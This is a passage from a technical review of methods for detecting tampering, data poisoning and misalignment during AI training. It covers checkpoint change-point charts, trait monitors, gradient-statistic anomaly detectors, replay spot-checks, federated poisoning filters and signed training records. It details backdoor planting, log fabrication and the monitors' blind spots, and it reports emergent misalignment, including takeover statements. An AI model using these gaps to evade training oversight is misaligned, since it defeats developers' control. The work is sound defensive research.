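Without a known precursor, developers can still track a behaviour across checkpoints and look for the point where it changes. Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) did this for grammar in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*. They trained a model on 100 million words and tested its checkpoints on 67 classes of sentence pairs, with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence in each pair. For each class, they measured the difference in log perplexity between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, which shows how strongly the model's predictions favour one over the other.

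In 34 classes, the model preferred the grammatical sentences both early and late in training, and in nine it did so only later. In the other 24, it preferred the ungrammatical ones early on, and in most of these it never recovered. Manna and colleagues suspect that common word pairs mislead the model before it has learned longer patterns. A chart that flags departures from earlier behaviour would miss such an error later in the run, because by then it is the model's normal behaviour.

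The researchers dated each change with two methods, one of which they call CUSUM. It is not the running chart that engineers use during monitoring, but a search of the finished series for the split with the largest value of

| mean after − mean before |

They also used *ruptures*, a software library for change-point detection. The table gives the average dates in training steps, out of 30,800.

| Grammatical preference | Classes | CUSUM | *ruptures* |
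|---|---|---|---|
| Correct early and late | 34 | 7,351 | 6,234 |
| Correct only later | 9 | 20,367 | 6,994 |
| Wrong early and late | 24 | 5,542 | 6,798 |

For the classes the model learned later, the two averages are more than 13,000 steps apart. The gap can be larger for individual classes, such as one about causative verbs, where CUSUM gives step 30,000 and *ruptures* gives step 8,200. For a class about questions, CUSUM gives step 350 and *ruptures* gives step 9,750. If these changes were signs of sabotage, the developer would not know which checkpoint to restore.

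The CUSUM formula probably explains some of the disagreement. Unlike the standard change-point score, it does not penalise splits that leave few checkpoints on one side. For the ten values 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, the standard score correctly puts the change after the fifth value. CUSUM uses the plain difference between the means on each side, which is 1.2 there but 1.56 just before the last value, so it puts the change before the last value. Manna and colleagues left out a few checkpoints at each end, which limits this problem but does not remove it. Among the 23 classes where the model ended with the wrong preference, seven have a CUSUM date of step 350, the second checkpoint.

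The researchers preferred CUSUM because it separated the groups in the table more clearly. This is weak evidence for CUSUM, since they had defined the groups using early and late averages of the same series.

### Searching for changes in all outputs

Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, searched for changes without first choosing a behaviour to track. They had Pythia checkpoints continue various prompts and measured how well an ideal classifier could tell whether a continuation came from before or after a given training step. The score is 0 if the continuations are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier is always right.

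With seven very short prompts, the score comparing neighbouring checkpoints had clear peaks near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000. But these peaks came from single checkpoints where the outputs changed sharply, then returned almost to normal at the next checkpoint. A damaged file, such as the 1B Pythia checkpoint at step 116,000, can produce the same pattern. When the researchers compared the six checkpoints before each point with the six after it, a peak remained near step 80,000, where the weights of one layer had also changed quickly.

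Averaging over several checkpoints filters out brief disturbances, but a live monitor would have to wait for six more checkpoints before it could calculate the score. The timing of the peaks also depended on the prompt, so choosing the prompts means choosing which behaviour to look at, even for a chart of total output distance.

### A threshold for behavioural shifts

Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, propose a simple definition that works for any behaviour with a score. If B(t) is the score at checkpoint t, a behavioural shift has occurred when

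| B(t) − B(t − 1) | > ε

where ε depends on the behaviour and the application. In their example, three successive versions of a medical chatbot recommend urgent care in 85%, 90% and 20% of emergencies. With ε set to 10 percentage points, the rise of 5 points is not a shift but the fall of 70 points is.

The threshold also has to allow for sampling error. Ciaperoni and colleagues used 93 emergency prompts, and the original model recommended urgent care on 29% of them, which gives a standard error of 4.7 points. If the errors at two checkpoints were independent, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of 6.7 points. A 10-point threshold would then be 1.5 standard errors, and an unchanged model would exceed it in about 13% of comparisons, or about 18 times in 133. Raising the threshold to three standard errors while keeping it at 10 points would take about 370 prompts.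 Using the same prompts each time should reduce the error, because the answers at neighbouring checkpoints will tend to agree.

The definition also misses gradual change. A score that falls by 2 points at each of 20 checkpoints ends up 40 points lower without crossing the threshold. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) test or a comparison with an older checkpoint would catch this.

Ciaperoni and colleagues also advise using a placebo to check that a shift comes from the intervention. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on harmful medical advice and another, the placebo, on correct advice with the same settings. The rate of urgent-care recommendations fell by between 9 and 29 points in the first copy, at 95% confidence, and did not change significantly in the placebo.

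### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour on subjects far from the training data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a model trained to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, including answers that expressed a wish to take over the world. They called this emergent misalignment.

Emergent misalignment does not occur in every model. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o, but among 12 open models they found it consistently in only two, both with more than 200 billion weights. They also tested checkpoints during training and compared each model with a copy trained on secure code. The largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, did not differ significantly from its secure-code copy at step 8 of 40, when one run had already learned 93% of the task. After that, its behaviour deteriorated sharply. Across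 the seven runs that became misaligned, the last safe checkpoint had learned an average of 93% of the task.

Schreiber and Goldstein therefore recommend stopping early. Their result means that a model can make almost all of its progress on the training task before the harmful change becomes visible, so a chart of task performance would give a monitor little warning. But "safe" here means only that the tests found no statistically significant difference, and a smaller deterioration may have begun earlier.

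### Gradient jumps when the data changes

A sudden change in the training data can be easier to detect than the change in behaviour it causes. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14B Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The gradient norm jumped at both switches, near steps 700 and 1,400. An alarm on this norm would have gone off if an insider had replaced safe data with risky data, but also if a developer had replaced risky data with safe data to correct the problem.

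The gradients were smaller during the safe phase, which Rao and colleagues interpret as a sign that the model needed weaker updates to learn safe advice. Answer length could also explain the difference, since the safe answers were originally much longer than the risky ones and averaging a gradient over more tokens tends to reduce its norm. The norm may therefore be a poor indicator of whether the data is harmful.

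The difference in length also distorted the results on behaviour. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to cure the misalignment, and further risky training did not bring it back. After the researchers matched the answer lengths, the model became misaligned again. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that the mismatch was in the safe answers Rao and colleagues generated, not in the datasets of the earlier studies they questioned. The false immunity is therefore a reason to check the safe data carefully, but not to doubt that emergent misalignment exists.

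Rao and colleagues also measured how sharply the weights changed direction between checkpoints, because an earlier study had linked a sudden turn to the start of misalignment. They saw a turn near step 200 of the first phase, but it did not coincide with a change in behaviour. In the later phases, the direction fluctuated whether the model was getting better or worse.

### Tracking named traits inside the model

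A chart can also follow specific traits in a model's activations, which avoids having to generate and grade answers at every checkpoint. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, used seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. For each trait, they gave the original model instructions to show it or to do the opposite, and took the difference between the average activations as the trait's direction d. At each checkpoint, they ran 115 neutral prompts and measured the movement along that direction:

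Δs = (average activation now − average activation at the start) · d

A statistical model trained on earlier fine-tuning runs, both harmful and harmless, then used the seven movements to predict how often the checkpoint would give misaligned answers. The researchers tested it on 468 checkpoints from runs on new datasets, using four models with 7 to 9 billion weights each. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. They also tested monitors based on other measurements.

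| Measurement | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Total distance between activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |
| Norm of the weight change | 50.2% | 16.7% |
| Norm of the weight change, by layer | 17.1% | 10.8% |

The traits performed far better than any measure of total change. A further experiment suggests this is because the combination of traits that changed is more informative than the amount of change. Nghiem and colleagues trained models on the same questions about extreme sports with either dangerous or sensible answers. In the Llama model, sensible answers moved the traits 72% as far as dangerous ones did, but the predicted rate of misalignment was only 21% as high.

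This monitor gives little advance warning. Across 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the behaviour crossed the 6% threshold in four runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. Its main benefit is showing developers which checkpoints need a full behavioural test.

It is also sensitive to the training recipe, like Howe's forecasters. After being calibrated on adapters, it missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints from full fine-tuning. It missed all of them on a 14B Qwen model it had not been calibrated on, and new calibration runs on that model reduced the miss rate to 16%. It also failed on models that were already misaligned at the start. A developer would therefore need to deliberately train some harmful models to calibrate it for each new setting.

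### Named behaviours or total distance

A chart of a specific behaviour can be much more sensitive than a chart of the total distance between checkpoints. Suppose a new ability affects 1% of the test passages and raises the natural log of each one's probability by 20. By the variance formula that Kishino and colleagues use, this adds about 0.003 bits per byte to the total distance. That is only 0.6 standard deviations late in Pythia's training, so a chart of total distance would probably miss the change, while a chart of only the affected passages would show an obvious jump.

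But somebody has to choose those passages beforehand, so charts based on them miss abilities that nobody thought to test and backdoors whose triggers are not in the tests. Arnold and colleagues note that the charts can also miss a change in how a model solves a problem if its score stays the same. Adding more tests catches some of these changes but also produces more false alarms.

Total distance can reveal a large, unexpected change, but it does not show what changed or whether the change is harmful. It sometimes keeps changing when the measured behaviour does not. *Crosscoding Through Time* reports that in the 1B version of OLMo, an open model, grammar accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, while the activations continued to change until training ended at 3 trillion. An alarm from total distance is therefore mainly a reason to run a broad set of behavioural tests.

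Those tests could give misleading results if a model behaves differently when it recognises an evaluation. Nghiem and colleagues monitor activations instead of answers partly to reduce this risk, but they did not test their monitor on models that recognise evaluations or on deliberately hidden backdoors.

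## Tests with tampering injected into training runs

Researchers can count a monitor's errors most easily when they tamper with training themselves, because they know which runs they altered. *SciCheck* uses this approach to test a monitor that compares the step-by-step record of one training run with that of a clean run. The monitor is meant for scientists who want to prove to one another that they trained a model as described, but a developer could also use it to look for an insider's tampering.

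### Comparing a run's record with a clean one

One scientist trains a model according to a published plan, and a second, the verifier, trains a reference model according to the same plan. Both record a snapshot of statistics after every batch. Seven of the statistics track the progress of training: the loss, its change since the last batch, the norm of the gradient, the norm of the weights, the norm of the weight change, and two measures of how consistently the gradient's entries share a sign. Six more describe the distribution of the gradient's entries: the share that are positive, three percentiles of their size, their skewness (asymmetry) and their kurtosis (how extreme the largest ones are). The snapshot also includes the norm of each layer's gradient.

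A small neural network, the anomaly model, learns to reconstruct stretches of 30 consecutive snapshots from the verifier's run. It gives a high score to steps that it reconstructs badly or that fit poorly with their neighbours. The monitor rejects a run if more than 30% of its steps score above a limit, which is set so that only 1% of held-out steps from the verifier's run exceed it. It also rejects a run whose effective signal, one of the two consistency measures, averages less than 40% of the verifier's. Both tests need the complete record, so they can't stop a run early or show when the tampering happened.

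The researchers tested three small architectures, each in three sizes of about 100,000, 300,000 and 500,000 weights. A plain network classified particle collisions, a convolutional network distinguished cats from dogs, and an autoencoder learned to compress and reconstruct handwritten digits. They trained 405 honest runs and 1,215 tampered ones, using three attacks with severity s set to 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5. The first attack reversed the sign of a random fraction s of the gradient's entries at every step. The second, label poisoning, gave a fraction s of the training examples the wrong label or, for the autoencoder, inverted the images. The third, a fabricated run, skipped the last fraction s of training and filled the record with noisy copies of earlier snapshots.

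### Why flipped signs lower the effective signal

The effective signal E compares the average of the gradient's entries, ḡ, with the average of their squares, q:

E = ḡ² / q

For a gradient with entries 3 and 1, ḡ is 2 and q is 5, so E is 0.8. Flipping the sign of the second entry lowers ḡ to 1 but leaves q at 5, so E falls to 0.2.

If each entry g flips with probability s, its expected value becomes

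(1 − s)g + s(−g) = (1 − 2s)g

The average therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2s while the squares stay the same, so

E after flipping ≈ (1 − 2s)² E

The effective signal falls to 64% of its honest value with s = 0.1, to 16% with s = 0.3, and to zero with s = 0.5. A cut-off at 40% should catch flips of more than about 18%. The actual threshold was between 14% and 18%, because honest runs scored slightly below the verifier's run. As expected, the test caught every run with s = 0.3 or 0.5. With s = 0.1, it caught 29% of the convolutional networks and none of the others.

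Sign flipping also exposes a weakness of measuring length alone. It doesn't change the size of any gradient entry, so the gradient norm stays the same, and with the simplest optimizer so does the length of that step. Even at s = 0.5, when the steps no longer have a consistent direction, an alarm on the length of single steps might not go off. The distance covered over many steps would shrink because the steps increasingly cancel out, so a checkpoint monitor would need a lower limit on that distance as well as an upper one.

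The effective-signal test works because the researchers could calculate how this attack changes the gradient. A backdoor learned from poisoned examples comes from ordinary, unflipped gradients, so there is no similar reason to expect E to fall.

### How much the statistics contribute

*SciCheck* has a further layer, a spot-check that re-runs random segments of the training. The researchers scored the layers together and separately using F1, which combines missed attacks and false alarms:

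F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + false alarms + missed)

A perfect monitor scores 1. Each comparison has five tampered runs and 15 honest ones, so a monitor that rejects all 20 scores 10/(10 + 15) = 0.40. A monitor that scores below 0.40 can still be useful. For example, one that catches a single tampered run with no false alarms scores 2/(2 + 4) = 0.33.

| F1 | Plain network | Convolutional network | Autoencoder |
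|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | 0.966 | 0.906 | 0.976 |
| Spot-check only | 0.966 | 0.922 | 0.976 |
| Statistics only, original limits | 0.278 | 0.411 | 0.315 |
| Statistics only, calibrated limits | 0.558 | 0.433 | 0.609 |

The full system rejected 4.4% of honest convolutional networks and no other honest runs. Almost all of its accuracy came from the spot-check. The anomaly model rejected almost nothing at its original limit of 30% of steps. The researchers then searched for the limits that gave the highest F1 for each architecture while rejecting fewer than 5% of honest runs. The last row shows the results.

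The calibrated scores are better than they look, because a third of the attacks were fabricated runs, which the statistics could not detect. A monitor that rejected all the remaining tampered runs and no honest ones would average 0.67. The autoencoder scored 0.609, close to that figure, while the convolutional network scored well below it at 0.433. Most of the advantage over two standard anomaly detectors came from the effective-signal test. *SciCheck* gives no separate score for the norm of the weight change, so it doesn't show whether that norm would work as an alarm by itself.

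The anomaly model detected label poisoning with an AUROC of 0.98 for the plain network and 1.00 for the autoencoder. But even the mildest version corrupted 10% of the training examples. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in a 13B model with 250 documents, which made up 0.00016% of its training data.

No detector had an AUROC above 0.56 on the fabricated runs, which is close to chance. The copied snapshots came from genuine training, and the added noise hid them from a test for repeated stretches. An insider who can write to the training log could similarly hide tampering by substituting statistics from an honest run. A developer should therefore compute these statistics on a system that the people running the training can't alter.

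F1 also depends on how common attacks are. In each comparison, one run in four was tampered with. The full system caught every sign-flipped convolutional network and had an F1 of 0.943. If only one run in 1,000 were tampered with, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give an F1 of about 0.04.

### Why one reference run is too few

The 5% limit on false alarms did not hold for new reference runs. The researchers chose the rejection limits using two random seeds and tested them on a third, with a new verifier run. They wrongly rejected 5.2%, 6.7% and 9.6% of honest runs for the three architectures (7, 9 and 13 out of 135). Most of these false alarms came from one unusual verifier run per architecture.

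This happens because the reference is a single honest run with its own random error. Suppose a statistic varies between honest runs with a standard deviation of σ, and the monitor rejects any run more than 1.645σ above the reference. If the reference were exactly at the true mean, the monitor would reject 5% of honest runs. With a single run as the reference, the difference between the two runs has a standard deviation of √2 σ, and the average false-alarm rate is about 12%. Using the average of five reference runs would lower the rate to 6.7%.

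The share of honest runs rejected can also be far from the average, depending on the reference run. If the only reference run is 1σ too low, the monitor rejects 26% of honest runs, and if it is 1σ too high, the monitor rejects 0.4% and misses more attacks. A developer with one reference run can't tell which case they are in. The calculation also assumes that they know σ, which they can only estimate from several honest runs.

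The reference must also match the monitored run closely. The verifiers had less data than the scientists they were checking, so in the main experiment they made more passes through their data to reach the same number of steps. When they matched the number of passes instead, the effective-signal test rejected 8.9% of honest plain networks, up from none. The shorter reference runs probably had a higher average effective signal because gradients tend to agree more early in training.

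*SciCheck* recommends calibrating on several reference runs. That would be easy for models this small, which train in seconds, but even with only one reference run, verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining the model.

### Re-running random segments

The spot-check avoids comparing different runs. The scientist divides the training into segments of 50 steps and saves a checkpoint at the start and end of each. They publish a cryptographic fingerprint of these checkpoints, so that they can't change them later. The verifier then picks ten segments at random, repeats each from its starting checkpoint with the same batches, and calculates

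error = ‖replayed end − recorded end‖ / ‖replayed end − start‖

An honest segment has an error near zero, caused by small rounding differences between computations. If the scientist never trained the segment and recorded its starting weights again as its final weights, the error is 1.

If a share s of the segments is fabricated and the verifier checks k of them, the probability that the run passes is at most

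(1 − s)^k

With k = 10, this is 35% for s = 0.1, 3% for s = 0.3 and 0.1% for s = 0.5. The measured rates were 31–49%, 2–4% and zero. The 49% was for convolutional networks and was mostly due to chance, since in 21 of the 22 runs that passed, the verifier had not picked a fabricated segment. To catch 95% of runs with 10% fabricated segments, the verifier would need to check 29 segments. Sign flipping and label poisoning affected every segment, so the spot-check caught them every time.

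Random checking is much weaker against a brief attack. The verifier catches a single altered segment only if that segment is among the 10 it picks. The chance is 12% for the convolutional network, which had 83 segments, and 1.5% for the plain network, which had about 660. This matters because Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in a Pythia model with only four fully poisoned batches, which would fit into one 50-step segment. Catching such an attack 95% of the time by random checks would require replaying 95% of the run.

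A tampered segment can pass even when the verifier checks it, if the tolerance is too loose. Rounding differences were larger for the convolutional networks, so some verifiers allowed errors of up to 0.84. In the remaining run that passed, the scientist had trained only 35 of the 50 steps in one checked segment, and its error of 0.58 was within that verifier's tolerance of 0.65. The scientist must also commit to the whole record before learning which segments the verifier will check, or they could tamper with the others without being caught.

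Replay can only show whether the training followed the plan. The verifier caught label poisoning by repeating the steps on the original, clean data. If an outsider had poisoned that data before training began, the replay would have reproduced the poisoned result exactly.

A statistical alarm could help by flagging which segments to replay. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar combination that ByteDance uses to detect faulty chips. The system runs quick consistency checks on individual operations, then confirms suspicious results with exact repeats or a second calculation that should match. Over 35 million GPU-hours, it found 18 incidents, or roughly one every eight days for a job with 10,000 GPUs, and slowed training by less than 1%. An equally sensitive first check for sabotage is hard to find, because the chips process a poisoned batch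 with correct arithmetic.

Other researchers have applied replay to language models. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) tested it on models with up to 2 billion weights, and *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) covers the fine-tuning of a model with 8 billion.

### Filtering updates in federated learning

Federated learning provides more evidence on false alarms, because the server receives many updates in each round and can compare them. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 papers on defences against poisoning. Krum, one of the older methods, compares the clients' updates and discards whole updates that look malicious. FLTrust compares each update with one the server computes from a small trusted dataset. FLDetector, the closest to checkpoint monitoring, predicts a client's next model from earlier ones and flags clients whose models keep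 differing from the prediction.

Some of these filters flag many honest clients. Dou, Wang and colleagues (*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, 2025) tested them on five image datasets with no attackers present. FLDetector flagged between 32% and 48% of clients, and FLAME, which groups similar updates and rejects outliers, flagged between 35% and 44%. The best version of the researchers' own method, which measures each client model's loss on a set of artificial examples, flagged at most 2%. It judges what the models do rather than how far apart their weights are, so this result supports function-space measures, although DeepSight, another older filter, also flagged at most 8%.

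The older filters did even worse on language models. *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) simulated ten clients, four of them malicious, fine-tuning a 7B Llama model together. The table gives averages over five backdoor attacks.

| Filter | Malicious updates caught | Honest updates flagged |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 16% | 50% |
| FreqFed | 23% | 52% |
| FedGraph | 96% | 2% |

In one test, FLAME and FreqFed flagged honest updates more often than malicious ones, which is worse than flagging at random. The malicious clients' updates were unusually similar because they shared a goal, while the honest clients' updates pointed in many directions because their data differed. A filter that treats the tightest group as normal will therefore keep the malicious updates. FedGraph instead uses the pattern of similarities between clients. When the clients' data differed most, it caught 85% of malicious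 updates and flagged 5% of honest ones.

These results need repeating on a better-trained model. Even with FedGraph, the trained model had a perplexity of about 350, which is very high for a 7B model and suggests that something else was wrong with the training. A single training run also has no group of attackers whose similar updates could expose them, although successive poisoned updates might resemble one another.

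FLAME's figures also show how badly a filter can perform outside the conditions its designers chose. Khan and colleagues found that about 30% of the 50 papers tested their defences only on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which models naturally resist poisoning, and 40% used simple attacks. High detection rates in this field therefore need careful reading, including the roughly 95–100% that *FIDELIS* (2025), the federated system most similar to *SciCheck*'s anomaly model, reports for training runs of six or more epochs.

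Malicious updates can escape detection when they stay within the ordinary variation among honest ones. *GShield* (2025) points out that differences between clients' data make honest updates vary widely, which weakens filters based on distance. *Self-Adaptive and Robust Federated Spectrum Sensing without Benign Majority for Cellular Networks* (2025) tested a filter on models that detect free radio channels. The filter missed narrowly targeted attacks in early rounds, when honest updates differed most, and late in training, when the malicious updates had become too similar to honest ones. Testing the models' accuracy on individual channels helped catch these attacks, but a developer looking for an unknown backdoor wouldn't know which behaviour to test.

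### The missing direct test

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run a sequential chart over the checkpoints of poisoned language models and reported how often it raises false alarms on clean runs. *PoTS* (2025) looks for backdoors during the fine-tuning of small language models, but it repeats training steps rather than charting distances.

The trait monitor of Nghiem and colleagues comes closest, although it judges each checkpoint separately and targets misalignment rather than backdoors. Its five false alarms look less serious when counted by run, because all of them came from runs that later became dangerous and none from the 12 test runs that stayed safe. With only 12 safe runs, however, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 22% per run, at 95% confidence.

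In *Sharp Gaussian approximations for Decentralized Federated Learning*, Bonnerjee, Karmakar and Wu (2025) approximated how much the whole path of an untampered federated training run should vary by chance. A developer can use their approximation to simulate many such paths and then set thresholds for detecting attacks. A checkpoint monitor needs thresholds like these, but the theory assumes that the loss has a single minimum, which isn't true of neural networks.

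An experiment with a language model suggests that simple norms may be slow to show a problem. In *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026), researchers distorted how much individual tokens counted during reinforcement learning. Early on, the gradient norm looked normal, but there was already a growing gap between the probabilities computed by the software that generates the model's answers and those computed by the software that trains it. The norm became clearly abnormal only when training collapsed.

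A direct test could be inexpensive. The clean runs could come from the 50 public training runs of small Pythia models that van der Wal and colleagues studied, 48 of which trained normally. If a chart with limits fixed in advance raised no alarms on those 48, researchers could be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate was below about 6% per run. For the poisoned runs, they could continue training from intermediate checkpoints, as Souly and colleagues did, with different amounts of poison and a clean continuation for each. They could then report how many attacks the chart detected and how many checkpoints it took to detect them.

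## Replaying and signing the training record

The main alternative to a statistical alarm is to repeat parts of the training and compare the result with the recorded weights, as *SciCheck* does in its spot-check. This requires an estimate of how closely two computations of the same step should agree, but not of how much checkpoints from honest training usually differ.

### Proof-of-learning

*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes an early version. The trainer hashes the training data and checkpoints, producing short fingerprints that change if anything in a file changes. A verifier later recomputes the training between some of the checkpoints and checks that everything matches the hashes.

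Jia, Yaghini and colleagues developed the idea in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), mainly to settle disputes over stolen models and to check work done on other people's computers. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals and records which examples went into each batch. For each pass through the data, the verifier picks the few intervals over which the weights changed most and repeats the training for those intervals. Each result must fall within a set tolerance of the recorded checkpoint.

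The method therefore uses weight-space distance to decide what to replay. This works against a forger who patches together unrelated checkpoints, because the joins appear as large jumps. It is less suited to finding poison. By the earlier estimate, five poisoned batches lengthen an interval of 1,000 steps by only about 1%, so that interval would rarely be among the largest. Language models also typically see most of their pretraining data only once, and the largest distances in that pass come early, so the verifier would hardly ever check the later intervals. Proof-of-learning also assumes a cheat who wants to avoid the computation that training requires, whereas an insider who poisons a run still does all of it.

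Other researchers soon found ways to fool the scheme. Some forged data that would lead from one chosen checkpoint to another. Others falsified only a modest share of the checkpoints, which a verifier who replays a small fraction of the run would probably miss. Replaying the whole run is impractical because it would take as much computation as the original training, as Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*

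### Testing what a checkpoint remembers

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for a test cheap enough to run on every checkpoint. They relied on the fact that a model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen. They defined the model's memory of a text as

memory = average loss on unseen texts − loss on this text

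If the loss is 3.20 on unseen texts and 3.15 on a text from the latest interval, the memory of that text is 0.05. In a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, the average memory of each stretch of data peaked at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it, then faded. Pythia models showed the same pattern.

This test catches an attack that charts of the distance between checkpoints miss. An attacker can hide a large jump between two checkpoints by inserting invented checkpoints along the straight line between them, so that every recorded distance is small. Choi and colleagues tried this and could even make the validation loss look like that of a real run, but the invented checkpoints had not memorized the data they had supposedly just been trained on.

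The test can also estimate how much of the declared data the trainer skipped. For each text, the verifier measures how much the model's memorization of it rose during the interval, then finds the share of texts whose rise falls in the range of the lowest 10% of unseen texts. If the model trained on all the data, almost no texts fall in that range. If the trainer skipped half of the data, the skipped half behaves like unseen text, so about 5% of all the texts fall in that range. Dividing 5% by 10% gives the skipped share, one half. Using a sample of 1% of the data, this method could distinguish honest intervals from those where the trainer had skipped 5%.

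The researchers estimate that their new tests require 1.3% of the original training computation. Their scheme also uses a hash of the whole dataset to determine the order of the data, so the trainer can't choose it. A carefully chosen order can steer a model even if every text is harmless.

However, the memory test can't detect data that the trainer added without declaring it, because the verifier can only test texts it knows about. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 50% more text to one interval, the test showed no difference, but the distance between the two checkpoints rose visibly. The distance also rose when they added only 5% more data of a different kind (computer code from GitHub). A distance chart can therefore reveal some undeclared data, but only large additions. Each interval contained about 490 million tokens, so even the 5% addition was about 25 million tokens, nearly 60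 times as many as in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to plant their gibberish backdoor.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect small additions or backdoors. They also suggest that a trainer might hide a suspicious jump by temporarily using a lower learning rate than the reported one.

### Checking one step at a time

Proof-of-Training-Steps, the method in *PoTS*, checks training while it is running. The trainer and an auditor start from the same checkpoint. The trainer performs one step, then reports the new weights, the batch and the settings. The auditor repeats the step but updates only the last few layers, or just the last one, which turns the model's internal numbers into word probabilities. The auditor rejects the step if its version of these layers is too far from the trainer's.

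Updating only the last layers saves time because the auditor doesn't have to compute gradients for the rest of the model. For a single step, this need not reduce accuracy, since the last layer's gradient is computed from the weights at the start of the step, before the earlier layers change. Over several steps, the trainer's earlier layers change while the auditor's stay frozen, and detection got worse in tests with up to four steps. The shortcut is also harder to use on runs that limit the overall length of the gradient, as the K2 Team's did, because the auditor would need to know that length, which depends on every layer.

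The researchers fine-tuned four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights: Llama-3.2-1B, Falcon-3-1B and two Qwen-2.5 models. One backdoor was meant to make the models refuse ordinary requests when the trigger was present, and the other to make them answer harmful ones. With 10% of each batch poisoned, the refusal backdoor worked on 16% to 56% of triggered requests. With 25%, it worked on 69% to 88%, but the models also refused about 15% to 46% of requests without the trigger, so an ordinary test would have exposed them. The backdoor for harmful requests was much harder to plant. With 75% of the data poisoned, the Llama model answered 59% of harmful requests with the trigger and 57% without it, so the training had mostly weakened its refusals in general.

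To measure detection, the researchers divided the distance between the attacker's weights and the auditor's by the same distance for an honest trainer. A ratio near 1 means the check can't distinguish the attack from honest training. When they checked only the last layer, the ratio rose markedly at 10% poisoned data in most models, but only from 50% in Llama. Checking a few more layers improved detection. The ratio also rose sharply when the trainer secretly ran up to three extra poisoned steps. A check was up to three times faster than a training step, so checking every step would add at least a third to the computation.

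These ratios are not detection rates, and *PoTS* does not report what share of attacks the method catches or what share of honest steps it wrongly flags. The false-alarm rate matters because the method sets its limit at a quantile of the distances in the auditor's own runs. If only one honest step in 1,000 exceeded the limit, the method would still flag about 143 steps in a run of Pythia's length.

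The researchers attribute the results to the last layers being sensitive to backdoors. A simpler explanation is that the trainer and the auditor used different batches. The trainer used a poisoned batch but reported a clean one, and the auditor repeated the step on the clean one. Replacing part of the clean batch with other harmless text would probably have changed the weights too. If the trainer had reported the poisoned batch, the two results would have matched.

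### Signing every update

Liu and Sharma made replay practical for a whole pretraining run. In their system, Training Witnesses, a recording program runs beside the training job and writes a record of every update. Each record contains hashes of the batch and the optimizer's state, and a compact sketch of the weights before and after the update. It also contains a hash of the previous record and a digital signature whose key expires after one use, so changing an old record would break the chain of hashes.

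After committing to each record, the program has a 1% chance of repeating that update with the declared training code. As in *SciCheck*'s spot-check, the trainer can't know in advance which parts will be checked. When the program repeats an update, it compares the sketch, the full optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight. It briefly keeps the necessary state in memory so it doesn't have to save a checkpoint at every step.

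The sketch is a low-rank projection, meaning that it multiplies each weight matrix by a much narrower matrix of fixed random directions. Take a row of three weights, (3, 0, 3), and the single direction (1, 2, 2)/3. The sketch is

(3 × 1 + 0 × 2 + 3 × 2) / 3 = 3

Changing only one weight changes this number. An attacker who wants to keep it at 3 has to change at least two weights together, for example by raising the first by 2 and lowering the second by 1. With l random directions, an edit that leaves the sketch unchanged has to change at least l + 1 weights in each row it touches. This makes small, careful edits between steps difficult, because the sketch after one update has to match the sketch before the next.

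Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. Training the largest model, split across two GPUs, took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory. They then added undeclared text to the training data, removed declared text, or replaced declared text with undeclared text, spreading the changes evenly through the run. The system repeated only 1% of updates and almost always detected all three kinds of attack at the amounts of poison that published attacks have needed. The memory test of Choi and colleagues could not reliably detect the added text.

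The researchers also tried to defeat the sketch by optimizing a model to behave differently on chosen texts without changing its ordinary outputs or its sketch. The sketch still revealed every modified model they plotted. An AI coding agent spent eight hours trying to forge a valid record and failed. These failures are reassuring, but the system has not had a professional security audit.

### How many altered steps a 1% check catches

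If the program repeats each step with probability p, and a repeat always reveals an altered step, the chance of catching at least one of k altered steps is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The table applies this formula to the poisoning attacks described earlier, assuming that the attacker hides the poison from the record.

| Undeclared poison | Altered steps | Chance of detection at a 1% check rate |
|---|---|---|
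| One batch | 1 | 1% |
| Four full batches, Pythia | 4 | 3.9% |
| 100 altered batches | 100 | 63% |
| 250 documents scattered through a Pythia-length run | about 250 | 92% |
| 2,500 documents, 4B agent | about 2,500 | nearly 100% |

Replaying a sample of steps easily catches scattered poison because it affects so many steps, even though such poison is almost impossible to see in a distance chart. Short bursts are harder to catch. Replaying 1% of steps would miss the four poisoned batches in Pythia 96% of the time, and catching them with 95% probability would require replaying 53% of all steps. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection, but that result depends on the poison being spread through the run.

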